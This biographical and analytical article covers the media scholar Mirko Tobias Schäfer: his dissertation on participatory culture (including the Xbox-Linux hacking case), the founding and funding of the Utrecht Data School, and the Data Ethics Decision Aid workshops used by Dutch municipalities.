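# Mirko Tobias Schäfer: from new media studies to the Utrecht Data School

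## Studies in Vienna and Utrecht, the doctorate and Bastard Culture!, 1996 to 2011

Mirko Tobias Schäfer is a media scholar and associate professor of AI, data and society at Utrecht University in the Netherlands. Dutch public bodies know him as a co-author of the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment, a set of questions for authorities considering using an algorithm, and as a co-founder of the Utrecht Data School, which teaches and does research through projects for outside organisations. He came to both through a study of how people use games consoles, photo sites and file-sharing programs, and what companies gain from that use.

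That study belongs to new media studies, the branch of media studies that deals with computers, software and the internet. While film scholars mostly interpret films, scholars of new media also have to read interfaces, licence agreements and technical standards, because these determine what users can do. Schäfer wrote his doctorate about participatory culture, the American media scholar Henry Jenkins's term for a culture in which audiences make, alter and share media instead of only consuming them. He later turned to datafication, the systematic recording of everyday activities as data that someone can analyse and act on, though much of what he described in the doctorate already fits this definition.

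### From Cisco's advertising to a doctorate

Schäfer finished school in Göppingen, in southern Germany, in 1996 and enrolled in theatre and communication studies at the University of Vienna. According to the preface to his dissertation, *Bastard Culture!* (Schäfer, 2008), he did construction work to pay the rent and then found a job at a small advertising company. The company had just won a contract from Cisco Systems, the market leader in routers, the machines that pass packets of data between networks. Its task was to introduce Cisco to Austria, which in practice meant explaining the internet to businesspeople between Vienna and Salzburg, who asked where it was located, which firm ran it and how long it was likely to be around.

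He enjoyed the work and felt he was watching history happen. But he kept thinking there was more to the internet than turning every corner shop into a web portal, and he found few scholars in Austria who wanted to study it. In 1999 he joined the new media programme that Utrecht University had recently set up. With friends in both countries he founded [d]vision, a Vienna festival for digital culture, which he helped to organise and curate from 2000 to 2002. Schäfer admits that the founders ran it on almost no budget and exploited the resources of the internet firms that employed them, which were collapsing at the time. He took his Vienna degree in 2002 and returned to Utrecht, where he split his time equally between junior teaching and research posts.

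He defended the dissertation on 1 December 2008. Frank Kessler and Joost Raessens supervised it. Raessens had already argued that users of interactive media can rework a program, whereas a film audience can only interpret a film. In 2009 Schäfer, Raessens and three Utrecht colleagues published an edited volume, *Digital Material*, on new media in everyday life. Schäfer's own chapter, *Participation Inside?*, opens with Napster, a program that millions of people used from the summer of 1999 to search for and download music. A 19-year-old student had written it. The program only indexed the music files on its users' computers and shared that information among them, so the users supplied the entire collection.

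Amsterdam University Press published the revised dissertation in 2011 under a licence that lets anyone copy and share it. The old subtitle had included the phrase "the extension of cultural industries"; the new one was *How User Participation Transforms Cultural Production*. Schäfer also added a section on Web 2.0 after the chapter's older material on Cisco. The publisher Tim O'Reilly had coined that label in 2005 for sites that depend on their users' contributions. Schäfer writes in *Bastard Culture!* that he chose the main title "brashly", for the way quite different people and practices blend together online. Hillegonda Rietveld, who reviewed the book for Times Higher Education (2011), traces the title to "bastard pop", which mixes two recordings into a third.

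### What users do knowingly, and what they do without noticing

Schäfer (2011) says he aims to deconstruct the ideology in the word "participation" and replace it with a pragmatic view. *Time* magazine had by then named the computer user its Person of the Year, and many scholars were writing in the same spirit. More people upload videos and edit encyclopaedias than before, but Schäfer argues that this does not show that power over culture has changed hands.

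He begins with advertising by Cisco, his former client. In its television advertisements of 1998, people from many countries spoke fragments of one monologue about the jobs that the internet would bring, with the question "Are you ready?" In a later campaign, "The Human Network", a child's voice described books that rewrite themselves and home videos that play everywhere at once. Participation meant access to markets and schooling in the first campaign and collaboration in the second. Cisco sold network equipment to businesses but aimed both campaigns at the general public. Schäfer argues that the company had to tell people what the internet was good for before it could sell its equipment. He contrasts the promises of democracy with allegations that Cisco and other firms supplied undemocratic states with tools for surveillance and censorship.

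He thinks scholars had adopted too much of this tone, and Jenkins is his main example. Jenkins based his account on research into fans, who write new stories about *Star Trek* characters or shoot their own *Star Wars* films. He defines a participatory culture as one with low barriers to artistic expression and civic engagement, strong support for making and sharing things, and informal mentoring of novices. Its members believe that their contributions matter and feel some social connection with one another. Schäfer points out that only the low barriers concern technology; the rest reads to him like a friendly club's rules of conduct. Fan communities may well work like this, but the vast number of users on a photo site produce something together even though they mostly never exchange a word and share no goal. Jenkins kept his definition anyway. *Defining Participatory Culture*, which he wrote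 with Ito and boyd, repeats it almost word for word.

Schäfer splits the concept of participation in two to cover both the club and the photo site. Explicit participation is what users do knowingly, whether for pay, for fun or out of conviction. His longest example is the Xbox, Microsoft's 2001 games console. It was built as an ordinary personal computer, with a 733 MHz Intel processor, 64 megabytes of memory, a hard disk and a network connection, and it ran a stripped-down version of Windows. Microsoft had restricted it to playing games, and it would run only signed code, meaning programs from companies that held a Microsoft licence. Andrew Huang, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was probably the first to break the protection, and he published his notes. Owners could then get round it by attaching a modchip, a small extra chip on the circuit board that let the console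 run any program, or by manipulating the software alone.

The Xbox-Linux-Project used this opening to put Linux, a free operating system, on the console. This turned hardware that Microsoft had subsidised in the hope of selling games into a complete personal computer. The long quarrel between Linux programmers and Microsoft added to the attraction. Skilled hackers worked on the project beside people who could not program, and the group wrote tutorials and ran a help service for newcomers. The project did not use Microsoft's development kit, which had leaked to other amateurs. They built hundreds of programs with it and so exposed themselves to copyright claims. The most popular of these programs turned the console into a player for films and music.

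Schäfer does not idealise the hackers. Many people modified their consoles mainly to play copied games, and businesses produced the modchips. A former member of SmartXX, one of the producers, told him that preparing a chip for production could cost up to 50,000 dollars. He is more interested in Microsoft's response. The Xbox 360, released in November 2005, had a media centre very like the amateurs' own. It also came with an official kit for hobby programmers, who could distribute their work for an annual fee of 99 dollars. At the same time, Microsoft made the operating system much harder to replace, and the amateur scene lost interest. Hobbyists had in effect done development work for the company. The claim that Microsoft learned from them is partly an inference from the likeness between the two products, since companies would hardly ever speak to Schäfer. One member of the Xbox team wrote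 on his weblog that the firm had worried about piracy and much less about homemade software.

Implicit participation, which requires no such determination, is Schäfer's term for the contributions that a platform's design draws from users as they use it, often without their noticing. For example, someone uploads holiday pictures to the photo-sharing site Flickr and adds a title and a few tags, which are freely chosen keywords, to find them again. Flickr stores the tags in a site-wide database and uses them to answer other people's searches. Yahoo's search engine also used them for image searches. The user has therefore done a little indexing for a search company without being part of a community, sharing a common purpose or thinking about cultural production.

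Tagging is a mixed example, because the user types the keyword on purpose and only loses sight of what happens to it afterwards. Schäfer allows for this by calling the two modes different but not mutually exclusive. YouTube and Skype are clearer examples. People who watch a video on YouTube generate data merely by watching. People who installed Skype, the internet telephone service, lent their own computers and connections to the network that carried everyone's calls, and their only decision about this was to accept the terms of use. Companies can use the data they collect in this way to improve a search function, study a market or target advertisements. This is datafication, though not under that name, and Schäfer writes in the book that "the most profitable user generated content is data".

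### The extension of the cultural industries

Both kinds of participation support the thesis in the dissertation's subtitle, that the culture industry has expanded into the places where users make things. The term "culture industry" comes from the Frankfurt School philosophers Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, who in the 1940s attacked film studios and broadcasters for producing standardised goods for a passive public. Schäfer shares their distrust of the owners but rejects their view of the public as passive, because he argues that users do make things. He also disagrees with the Web 2.0 enthusiasts who believed that users had overthrown the industry. The new kind of media company produces little or no content itself. It runs the platform on which others produce content, and it controls that platform much as the old monopolies controlled their studios and channels.

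Schäfer divides what users do into three kinds. In accumulation, people add to commercial material, as fans do. In archiving, they store and order it. In construction, they make new things outside the established industry, such as free software. All three happen on YouTube, where one company owns the platform and the traffic. Fans post clips from television shows, others keep old recordings available, and software developers publish films of their own work.

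The dissertation sorts companies' reactions to active users into confrontation, implementation and integration. Confrontation means that a company tries to stop users with laws and technical locks. As Coletta summarizes the chapter in his review of *Bastard Culture!*, the music industry responded to file sharing with copyright enforcement, aggressive campaigns and software that restricts copying. Implementation is a subtler approach in which the company builds users' habits into its interface and business model, as the large social networks do, and decides through menus and terms of use which habits will flourish. With integration, users also have a say in the design and the rules, and Wikipedia is the standard example. Schäfer suggests that integration could serve as a model for a culture in which society settles the guiding ideas of its technology through public debate and democratic decision.

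The distinction between the last two is hard to maintain. The dissertation discusses Google Maps, the music service Last.fm and Wikipedia under integration. Outside programmers could build on Google's maps, but Google set the terms, and Schäfer himself describes such programming interfaces as powerful gatekeepers. Wikipedia's users have far more say over Wikipedia than Google Maps users have over Google. If integration means that users share in setting the rules, Wikipedia may be the only clear example of the three.

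### Design as a decision about other people

Much of this depends on a view of technology that Schäfer took from the sociology of science, particularly actor-network theory. This method, used by Bruno Latour and others, counts objects as well as people among the participants in an event. Schäfer illustrates it with a park bench that is long enough for people to sleep on. A designer who wants to prevent this adds an armrest in the middle. The armrest makes a by-law against sleeping there unnecessary, and most passers-by will not notice its purpose.

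Schäfer uses three terms to analyze such cases. Affordance, a word he borrows from the design theorist Donald Norman, is what a material or an object allows people to do with it. Design is how the maker shapes the object for an intended use. Appropriation is what users then do with it, including things the maker never foresaw. The Xbox had the affordances of a computer but the design of a toy, and this conflict encouraged users to appropriate it. Unlike the maker of a bench, a software maker can go on designing after the sale. A company can send out an update that closes the gap through which users had altered the product, and many owners will not notice.

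Schäfer warns against assuming that every technical feature hides a political intention. Tim Berners-Lee and Robert Cailliau, who developed the World Wide Web at the physics laboratory CERN, made its page language simple and gave the main technologies away. People later saw this as a commitment to openness. Schäfer notes that several groups at CERN were working on similar systems at the time, and that a small team without money needed many users quickly. He nevertheless calls the openness of the web's standards a social programme. The same feature can result from practical pressure or from conviction, and one that began as a convenience can take on political meaning later. Finding out which values a system carries therefore requires asking who made which decisions and under what constraints. His later work for public bodies starts from the same question.

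### Reviews, objections and replies

Reviewers liked the book. Nico Carpentier, a Belgian media scholar who has written widely on participation, reviewed it in the *European Journal of Communication*. Schäfer's website quotes him as finding the arguments detailed, well written and convincing, though it may leave out harsher parts of the review. Even the quoted praise is qualified, because the arguments convince Carpentier that a participatory media "(sub)culture" exists, which is a more limited claim than that cultural production has been transformed. Times Higher Education praised the detail of the case studies and the model they offer for further work, but mentioned "a few structural quirks". Part of the book reappeared in 2013 in the textbook *Doing Cultural Studies*.

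Claudio Coletta, then at the University of Trento, wrote a warm review for the Italian journal *Tecnoscienza* with one substantial criticism. He argues that by concentrating on users and design, the book neglects how work is organised inside the global companies, where design and appropriation may be just as contested as among the hackers. The criticism is fair, and it affects the book's argument as well as its coverage, because Schäfer claims that firms absorb what users invent but never saw the offices where this happens. Schäfer partly answers it in the book. Hackers and forum moderators had talked to him freely, and his students had interviewed many people from the console scene, but he found it almost impossible to get even a statement out of a company. The Utrecht Data School would later solve this problem of access by offering organisations a service. Almost all the people who modified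 consoles were men, which is at odds with the promise of participation for everyone, and Schäfer concedes that his study could not analyse this properly either.

A deeper disagreement concerns the word "participation". Jenkins interviewed Schäfer about the book on his own website in May 2013, and a year later both men joined Carpentier in a published forum, Allen, Bailey and colleagues' *Participations* (2014). There Carpentier reserves the term for situations in which the people involved in a decision hold roughly equal power over it, and he adds that not everything called participation qualifies. By that standard the holidaymaker on Flickr does not participate, because she has no say in decisions about Flickr, and "implicit participation" looks like a euphemism for being useful to a company.

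Schäfer partly accepts this point. In the forum he says that the story of new media as a liberating force draws on explicit participation, whereas implicit participation turns users' activity into a commodity and leaves participation as "a mere rhetoric". His example is Facebook, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, invited users to vote on the terms of use in a video that reminded Schäfer of a presidential address. The book had also warned that taking part in production is not the same as sharing power. The two scholars therefore agree on the facts about Flickr and Facebook but differ over vocabulary. Carpentier's narrower usage has the advantage that companies cannot make their data collection sound better by calling it participation. Schäfer's usage is probably more useful for studying platforms, because it lets researchers describe within a single scheme how the same person, on the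 same site, moves from deliberate work to unwitting contribution.

Schäfer disagrees, however, with the critics who call all such activity unpaid labour. In the forum he calls that argument "rather shaky" and would prefer that they study how companies move cultural goods, such as people's photographs and conversations, from common possession into commerce. He also asks his colleagues to pay less attention to the interface and more to the databases behind it. Allen and colleagues also record his worry about enthusiasts in public administration, who he says dream of governing through data mining and of apps that give citizens small tasks. People may then help to solve everyday problems, while the question of how to distribute wealth and responsibility is no longer discussed.

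## Founding the Utrecht Data School and paying for it, 2013 to 2019

Thomas Boeschoten, a master's student in new media at Utrecht, was unhappy about the lack of data analysis in his programme. Schäfer, who taught there, also wanted a course in digital methods, the use of software to collect and analyse the data people leave behind online. Such a course takes many teaching hours, and there was no money for one. Schäfer and Boeschoten asked public bodies, companies and charities to pay for it by commissioning research from the students (Schäfer and van Schie, *Utrecht Data School*, 2019).

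Dutch universities sort their research money into three streams. The first comes from the university itself. The second comes from competitive grants, chiefly from the Dutch Research Council (NWO) and the European Research Council. The third comes from companies, charities, foundations and government organisations, which usually pay for a particular piece of work. Schäfer had done badly in the second stream. In a later university interview, *Engaged research and teaching respond to urgency and needs*, he told ten Berge that he never won a Veni, NWO's grant for early-career researchers, and that this often means "a subscription to NWO rejections".

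He did win some smaller grants. Schäfer's list *Research Projects* includes a visit grant from the Austrian Science Fund and a 30,000-euro project, funded by NWO in 2014, to compare projects that use government data. It also includes two commissions from 2011, including a map of Dutch politics on Twitter for the Rathenau Instituut, which studies the effects of technology on society. He was therefore used to working for clients before the school existed, but building a course on such work was new.

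The first edition ran from February to April 2013 inside Schäfer's existing course on participatory culture and brought in contracts worth 35,000 euros. The clients included the Ministry of Infrastructure and the Environment and Unicef Netherlands, which had more than 200,000 Twitter followers but knew little about what groups they formed or what they cared about. The money paid for Boeschoten's work as an instructor, which the department had no budget for. In his launch announcement, *Utrecht Data School* (2013), Schäfer wrote that the school did not compete with commercial agencies, because students were free to experiment with the data and clients would afterwards know better which specialist to hire. A second edition that autumn, with the city of Utrecht among the clients, brought in another 35,000 euros. A third, in spring 2014, brought in 75,000 euros and trained students and practitioners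 in data journalism for a programme of the aid organisation Oxfam Novib.

### Three fellowships and a book

Schäfer held three fellowships as the school was getting established, according to his *Biography*. The first was at the University of Applied Arts in Vienna in 2012 and 2013. He used the Austrian grant to study art labs, hacker spaces and maker communities, which were similar to the console hackers in his book. He was a postdoctoral researcher at Utrecht's Centre for Humanities in 2014 and 2015, and a Mercator Fellow at the NRW School of Governance of the University of Duisburg-Essen in 2016. The governance fellowship suited his work, since his students were by then working inside town halls.

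In 2017 he and his Utrecht colleague Karin van Es published *The Datafied Society*, an edited volume about studying culture through data. Schäfer summarises its argument in *Interview on Entrepreneurial Research*, a conversation with Masson and van Es. Digitised archives and data from web platforms give humanities scholars access to new material, and the same data now affect government, the public sphere and private life. To say anything useful about this, scholars need some statistics and programming, and they need to ask which institutions collect the data and why. Two contributors, Bernhard Rieder and Theo Röhle, call this combination "digital Bildung", after the German word for education as the forming of a whole person.

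The school was equally sceptical of the software it used. Its researchers noticed that Gephi, a popular program for drawing networks, did not record the choices a user made while making a picture. They worked with the university's Humanities Lab to write an extension that logs those choices.

### From the first meeting to the symposium

The school soon extended its course from one term to two. In Utrecht University's *New two-term practicum data analysis at Utrecht Data School*, Boeschoten explains that the team had been squeezing basic training and a full project into one term, and Schäfer adds that many clients wanted a second project anyway. The new course, called a practicum because it teaches practical skills, lasted half a year and took on three outside partners at a time.

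Schäfer and van Schie write that a project had to fit the school's research interest in datafication, teach the students something and be ethically acceptable. They preferred partners from public administration, the media and public space, but sometimes made exceptions. They first turned down Walraven, a maker of fasteners for the building trade, because it belonged to none of these fields, but later accepted it because it offered its complete database and a good deal of its senior managers' time.

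The school and the partner met at least three times before any work began. At the first meeting, the partner explained what it did with data and what it hoped to do, and the school explained that under the university's rules for contract research it could promise its best effort but not a polished product. At the second, they drew up research questions and a project plan, and the school then sent a cost estimate. At the third, about two months before the start, they wrote a problem statement for the students and settled practical matters such as privacy law and whose computers the students would use. The fee was small by commercial standards, but the partner also had to contribute its own staff's time.

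The students came from media studies, anthropology, psychology, computer science and other subjects, and working professionals could join them. Some had to start by learning Excel. The students spent the first three months collecting and cleaning data, analysing networks and drawing charts, and were introduced to the programming language Python. They spent the next three months on a commissioned project, usually at the partner's offices, and met weekly in class to compare progress. Each team wrote a research report and presented its results at a symposium, where the partners questioned one another's teams as well as their own.

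### Burglaries in Gouda

A 2018 project shows what students could find out this way. Gouda, a town between Utrecht and Rotterdam, had 20 burglaries per 1,000 homes in 2016, more than twice the average for its police unit, according to DSP-groep's *Hot spotaanpak Goverwelle*. In 2017 a newspaper ranked the risk in Gouda and two neighbouring municipalities as the highest in the country, and a member of parliament raised it with the government (Van Dam and Blok, *Vragen van het lid Van Dam (CDA)*, 2017). The town had already analysed data on offenders, victims and their addresses, and now wanted to know whether burglaries were related to the surroundings.

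Four students combined the police's burglary records with more than twenty municipal datasets. They grouped the possible factors under weather and time, neighbourhood quality, social cohesion and perceived safety, and examined details such as trees, street lamps, dog ownership, neighbourhood WhatsApp groups and whether kitchens faced the street or the garden. Because some records contained postcodes and house numbers, data protection officers from the town and the police helped plan the research, and the students could analyse the sensitive data only on the town's computers inside the town hall.

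Trees, WhatsApp groups and the position of kitchens all correlated with burglaries, but Schäfer and van Schie warn that not all of these correlations are causal. Residents may well set up a WhatsApp group because their street has already had burglaries. They use such groups to warn one another about suspicious people, which one would expect to reduce burglary, but the students could not establish whether the groups had any effect of their own. Leafy streets may likewise differ from bare ones in many other ways that affect burglary. The position of the kitchen could plausibly matter because, if it faces the street, the living room faces the garden and nobody is looking out at the front in the evening. This remains a hypothesis, because the students had only existing records of the town and could not vary one factor while holding the others constant.

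A more basic problem was that Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, drew Gouda's districts differently than the town did, which in two cases misrepresented the number of burglaries. The office promised to adopt the town's boundaries. Someone who saw only the finished map would not have noticed the error, which is a good reason to have students clean the data themselves.

The town and the police agreed to keep using the students' analysis for two years. It is easy to credit such work with a fall in burglaries. In nearby Utrecht, the municipality used an algorithm from 2016 to 2023 to predict burglary risk by neighbourhood. The algorithm's entry in the public register of algorithms mentions that burglaries have decreased since it came into use. In Gouda, burglaries were already falling before the students began.

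Gouda also became a longer-term partner. It joined Almere, Woerden and the province of South Holland in the Dataworkplace, a joint programme with the university's School of Governance on how local authorities change when they work with data. NWO had rejected the original application, but the authorities found the plan useful enough to pay for two years of it themselves. The programme started in January 2019, and the university's rector officially opened it that September, according to Data School's *Opening DataWorkplace* (2019). In Utrecht University's *Dataworkplace*, Schäfer insists that this was not commissioned research, since both sides contributed knowledge. He calls the general approach "land and expand", which means starting with a small project, earning trust and finding out what else the organisation needs.

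### Research by way of a service

The school's partners invited students in and gave them desks, unlike the companies in *Bastard Culture!*. Schäfer came to value this access more than the fees. He named the method entrepreneurial research, in which the researcher offers a service that people in a field need and uses it to get inside that field and study it. For example, researchers who lead a data ethics workshop help a town's officials examine a project, and they also hear how the officials justify what they do.

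In academic entrepreneurship, scholars start with a research finding and sell it through a patent, a licence or their own company. Schäfer's method reverses this order, and the purpose of the selling is to produce findings. The distinction can be unclear in practice, because the school also licensed its ethics workshop to outside consultants, but he describes such income as a way to pay for more research.

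His favourite precedent is Marienthal, an Austrian village where most residents lost their work when the textile factory closed. In 1931 Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld, Hans Zeisel and their colleagues went there to study the effects of unemployment. They collected clothes for the villagers, taught sewing and arranged medical consultations. The help was sincere, and it also earned them enough trust that residents kept diaries of their days and recorded their spending.

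The comparison with Marienthal explains the Data School's access well but not its funding. Nobody in Marienthal paid the researchers, whereas the organisations the Data School studies often pay it. Lazarsfeld's work after he emigrated to the United States is a closer, though less comfortable, precedent for that arrangement.

### Lazarsfeld, Adorno and the radio networks

In 1937 Lazarsfeld became director of the Princeton Radio Research Project, which the Rockefeller Foundation funded. In *Data dependencies and funding prospects*, Pooley (2021) uses memos and letters to reconstruct what followed. The foundation's charter limited the project to studying listeners within the existing commercial system. The project depended on the networks for its data, and one of its associate directors, Frank Stanton, was head of research at CBS. Lazarsfeld hired Theodor Adorno to run the work on music. Adorno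 thought one could not understand listeners without asking who produced the programmes and for what profit, and he said so in October 1939 in a talk to an audience that included network officials. John Marshall, the foundation's officer, then made further funding conditional on Adorno's removal. Lazarsfeld tried to find a compromise but failed.

Lazarsfeld had been stricter with another critic, James Rorty, a journalist he had hired to help with a study of radio commentators. Rorty kept interviewing the commentators when he was supposed to collect data about their audience. Lazarsfeld complained in a memo that this was a "listener project" and in 1939 refused to pay him any more. Pooley concludes that researchers who need data and future grants learn for themselves which questions to leave alone, a subtler process than companies silencing their critics. Lazarsfeld felt this pressure himself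 and in 1948 compared it to walking a tightrope.

In his talk Adorno had dismissed the project's studies of listeners as "administrative research", and in 1941 Lazarsfeld adopted the label and defended it in *Remarks on Administrative and Critical Communications Research*. He defines administrative research as work done for a public or private agency, which wants to know who its audience is and how to reach it. Critical research, which he credits to Adorno's colleague Max Horkheimer, starts by examining how the media are organised and controlled, and whether they threaten human values. Lazarsfeld wanted to combine the two and suggested, for instance, studying the ideas that never reach the public because nobody would profit from broadcasting them. Others doubt that his offer amounted to much, and McLuskie, in *Founding U. S. Communication Research in the Viennese Tradition*, accuses him of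 a "silent suppression" of critical theory.

Schäfer had earlier been closer to the other side of this dispute. His book took the term "culture industry" from Adorno and Horkheimer, and Pooley traces some of the roots of their essay on it to the radio studies that Marshall stopped. Two years after the book appeared, Schäfer was asking ministries for commissions.

### Schäfer's replies

When Masson and van Es put the comparison to him in 2018, Schäfer accepted that his work, like administrative research, is descriptive, since it records who uses which data, for what purpose and with what skills. But he said that the school then uses these observations to criticise more broadly how algorithms change government and citizenship, and that its workshops push officials to question their own projects. He blamed the old dispute for media scholars' reluctance to do applied research, and thought that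 they mostly lecture to their own students as a result. In his *Field Notes* (2019), he mocks colleagues who support their theories with "a mere 13 interviews".

Against the charge of dependence, Schäfer and van Schie write that the practicum could run with a single partner if necessary, so the school never had to accept a project for the money. In his chapter *Inside Datafication* (2024), Schäfer adds that any member of the management team can veto a partner without giving a reason, and he lists some of the requests the school turned down. A manager at a large European bank wanted to match defaulting debtors with their social media contacts, on the theory that their friends would not repay loans either. The US Department of Homeland Security wanted comments on an ethical framework. The school also declined a Google-commissioned project whose conditions would have limited its academic freedom.

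These refusals are good evidence against the cruder charge, that clients dictate what the school does. They are weaker evidence against Pooley's, because a researcher who has learned to avoid a question won't have to refuse anything. Some of Schäfer's own remarks count against him on this point. He practises what he calls, after the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, "suspended judgement", which can mean holding back criticism that would end a conversation too early. An anthropologist would defend this as ordinary fieldwork manners, and it may be the only way to hear what officials really think, though an anthropologist's hosts do not usually pay for the research. Partners can also ask the school to delay publication or leave out sensitive findings.

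One case suggests that the students did not simply flatter their hosts. Their project revealed that their contact at the host organisation had failed to get other departments to cooperate, and the organisation ended his contract. Schäfer mentions this as an example of how researchers can become "complicit in undesirable ways". An unwelcome finding may also hurt a mid-level employee more than the organisation that commissioned the project.

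The narrowing of research is harder to rule out, and Schäfer largely concedes it. He told ten Berge that he no longer sets his own agenda but is partly led by urgent questions in society. He regards this as a gain because it made his research more concrete and useful. Yet the questions that reach him come mainly from organisations with a budget. He says in the same interview that small municipalities often have neither time nor money for research, so assignments from them are hard to get. In *Investigating the Datafied Society*, Schäfer, van Es and Muis (2023) state that living on contract research alone would create financial dependence and a bias towards the problems of the day. They credit their independence partly to the university, which pays some of the running costs and research time. The third stream therefore supplements the other two, and Schäfer rejects the idea that it could make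 up for cuts to them.

### What it cost

Schäfer and van Schie complain much more about their own university than about depending on clients, although colleagues who asked about the model usually assumed that this dependence was the main difficulty. Companies and public bodies made the school's staff attractive offers, while the university avoided permanent contracts, so people tended to leave after two years, just when they had become most useful. Most projects lasted three to six months, which made long-term planning nearly impossible. The accounting software projected four years ahead and therefore always showed the school in deficit, although the school earned its money before spending it.

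In the early years Schäfer and the lecturer also wrote less for publication than they wanted to, because Schäfer was busy finding partners and the lecturer was building the course. Later the school's income paid for research time and conference travel, and younger colleagues could publish their work. But Schäfer admitted in 2018 that the team sometimes abandoned a promising line of research because it had to start the next paid project.

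He returned to the method in 2024 in *Collaborative Research in the Datafied Society*, which he edited with van Es and Tracey Lauriault. By then the school reported directly to two deans and was still funded almost entirely by outside money. In his chapter he describes the method's purpose more confidently than the 2019 account did, grouping it with the Marienthal study and Bruno Latour's laboratory studies as a way of understanding organisations from within. He is no more positive about the working conditions. He writes that an entrepreneurial researcher has two jobs and that universities hardly reward the second, so scholars on temporary contracts cannot risk their careers on it.

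## The Data Ethics Decision Aid, 2016 to 2021

The Data School's best-known service grew out of a commission from its home city, Utrecht. In 2014 and 2015 the Dutch government handed most social welfare tasks, such as youth care and help for the unemployed, to the municipalities without giving them enough resources. Siffels, van den Berg and colleagues (2022) write in *Public Values and Technological Change* that many municipalities saw data analysis as the most efficient way to cope. Privacy law governed how officials handled personal data but left them other choices, such as whether residents should have a say in a project. These choices belong to data ethics, the study of the moral problems raised by data, algorithms and their use. Martin Jansen, who managed data-driven work at the city, commissioned the school to look into these choices.

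The work began with eight interviews in December 2015 and January 2016, according to *Data Ethics Decision Aid (DEDA)* (Franzke, Muis and Schäfer, 2021). The interviewees included a security officer, an analyst whose company sold data to municipalities, and a privacy officer who said, "People expect developments, we cannot sit still!" Staff and students of the school spent almost a year examining how the city used data. Aline Franzke, then a master's student in applied ethics, turned what they learned into a structured group discussion called the Data Ethics Decision Aid, or DEDA.

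Accounts of who paid for it seem to conflict. Schäfer and van Schie write that the city commissioned a guideline in 2016, but also that the school paid an employee for almost a year to develop the prototype. The first poster, Utrecht Data School's *Data Ethics Decision Aid* (2017), lists the city as the client. Schäfer told Masson and van Es that the school could afford the investment only because other projects had brought in enough money. Most likely, the city commissioned the study and the guideline, while the school paid the employee who turned them into a working tool. None of these accounts gives the city's fee, so the exact split is unknown. The school and the university kept the copyright, which later allowed them to sell licences.

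### From a list of values to a poster

The first prototype was a general list of values and rules that gave officials little help with specific projects. The school showed it to the civil servants it had interviewed and revised it after each meeting. The next version had separate modules on topics such as consent and bias, and a list of ways to alter or abandon a project. The civil servants still found they had to do too much of the work alone, so the developers put the questions on a poster for a group to discuss around a table.

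In November 2016 ten researchers tried out the result. It included a step in which participants judged their project by several ethical theories, such as utilitarianism (based on the consequences of an action) and virtue ethics (based on character). The researchers managed this easily, but it confused civil servants, who mostly had no training in philosophy. In version 2.0 participants compare the project with the values of their own organisation instead.

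This made DEDA easier to use, but it also means a project can only be as good as the values its owners start with. Franzke and colleagues defend the choice with ethical pluralism, the view that people who disagree often hold the same basic norms and interpret them differently. That is plausible in a town hall, where officials serve an elected council and mostly agree on their public role, but less so in a company. Siffels and colleagues describe a commercial workshop where a participant proposed pretending, for the sake of efficiency, that the clients did not matter.

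### A workshop in Groningen

On 2 June 2020, Groningen city staff used DEDA to examine a plan to renew the city's social services software. Gemeente Groningen's *Verslag sessie met De Ethische Data Assistent (DEDA)* (2020) records the discussion, which took place in two groups, each with a moderator. A workshop usually takes three to four hours, with four to eight people around each poster. Each group should include a data analyst, the project leader, a policy adviser, a privacy officer and someone with practical knowledge of the field. Utrecht Data School's *Op weg naar een datagedreven gemeente* (2021) also recommends including a communication adviser, any outside firm building the system and, if possible, a politician.

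The poster of that period had 46 questions. The designers arranged them in a spiral so that nobody could read them all from one seat and participants had to read them aloud to one another. They hoped this would make it harder for managers to dominate their staff. Like the armrest on the park bench in *Bastard Culture!*, the layout steers people's behavior without a written rule.

Participants first describe the project, its purpose, the people it could affect, and its benefits and risks. This first step took one Groningen group longer than planned because its members did not agree on what the project covered. Participants then work through eleven clusters of questions, first six about the data and then five about the project's place in the organisation and society.

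| Cluster | Typical question |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | Can someone on the team explain the algorithm to the public? |
| Sources | Where do the data come from, and when will they be out of date? |
| Anonymisation | Who holds the key that can restore people's identities? |
| Visualisation | How else could the team present the results? |
| Access | Who can see the data, and on what conditions? |
| Sharing and reuse | For what new purposes could someone use the data? |
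| Responsibility | Which laws apply, and who is ultimately responsible? |
| Communication | What is the plan if something fails? |
| Transparency | Can residents object or opt out? |
| Privacy | Do the data give insight into residents' personal lives? |
| Bias | Whom do the data leave out, and could the project contribute to discrimination? |

The bias questions also cover feedback loops, in which a system's results return to it as new data. For example, if software sends more police to a district because police found more crime there, the extra officers will find still more, and the software will send police there again.

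One of the two groups in Groningen could not say who was ultimately responsible for the project and made finding out an action point. The other knew at once that it was the director of income services, who had commissioned the project.

Participants then name the organisation's three most important values and check whether their answers reflect them. One group could not settle on three and listed nine. Its best discussion was about whether a neighbour should be able to look at a resident's file if the resident wants this. Allowing it would be helpful, but to be reliable the city must establish who is behind a dubious email address and whether the resident has properly authorised that person. DEDA has no formula for weighing one value against another, so the group has to debate the choice and write down its decision and reasons.

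This group agreed to continue on condition that the city communicated clearly about the project's purpose and about access to residents' data, and that politicians helped decide how far to go with algorithms. The other group's condition was that the project should be transparent and contribute to all its goals, which hardly restricts it, since the group had just written those goals into its own definition. The most important action point was a social and political debate about algorithms in Groningen, but the report names no one to organise it.

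Franzke and colleagues regard such records as a means of accountability, because journalists, council members or residents can ask to see why officials designed a project as they did. Groningen's report, which is on the city's website, shows what concerned the staff but not whether anyone acted on those concerns.

### What the workshops achieve

To measure the effect, the school surveyed 136 participants at 12 workshops in 2018 and early 2019. Participants rated their agreement with five statements before and after the workshop, including that they knew the benefits and pitfalls of data projects and that they could justify their decisions about data. Franzke and colleagues report that the ratings rose for all five statements, most among people who had rated themselves low beforehand.

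The survey shows that participants felt better informed, but it cannot show much more, because people who have just spent an afternoon on a subject will probably rate themselves higher, and those who start low have the most room to rise. The paper acknowledges that the answers are subjective and that its authors know little about how DEDA works when other people moderate. It declares no conflict of interest, although two of the three authors worked for the school that sold the workshops.

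Hans van Wijk evaluated DEDA as an outsider in a 2019 thesis, studying its use at a small municipality, a ministry and a health organisation. He found that it brings in many kinds of expertise early in a project and protects against tunnel vision, but suggested adding a question about evaluating projects afterwards. The school accepted his suggestions. However, better discussion does not guarantee better projects, and Siffels and colleagues admit that they do not know what organisations did with their decisions after the workshops.

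### Participants as research subjects

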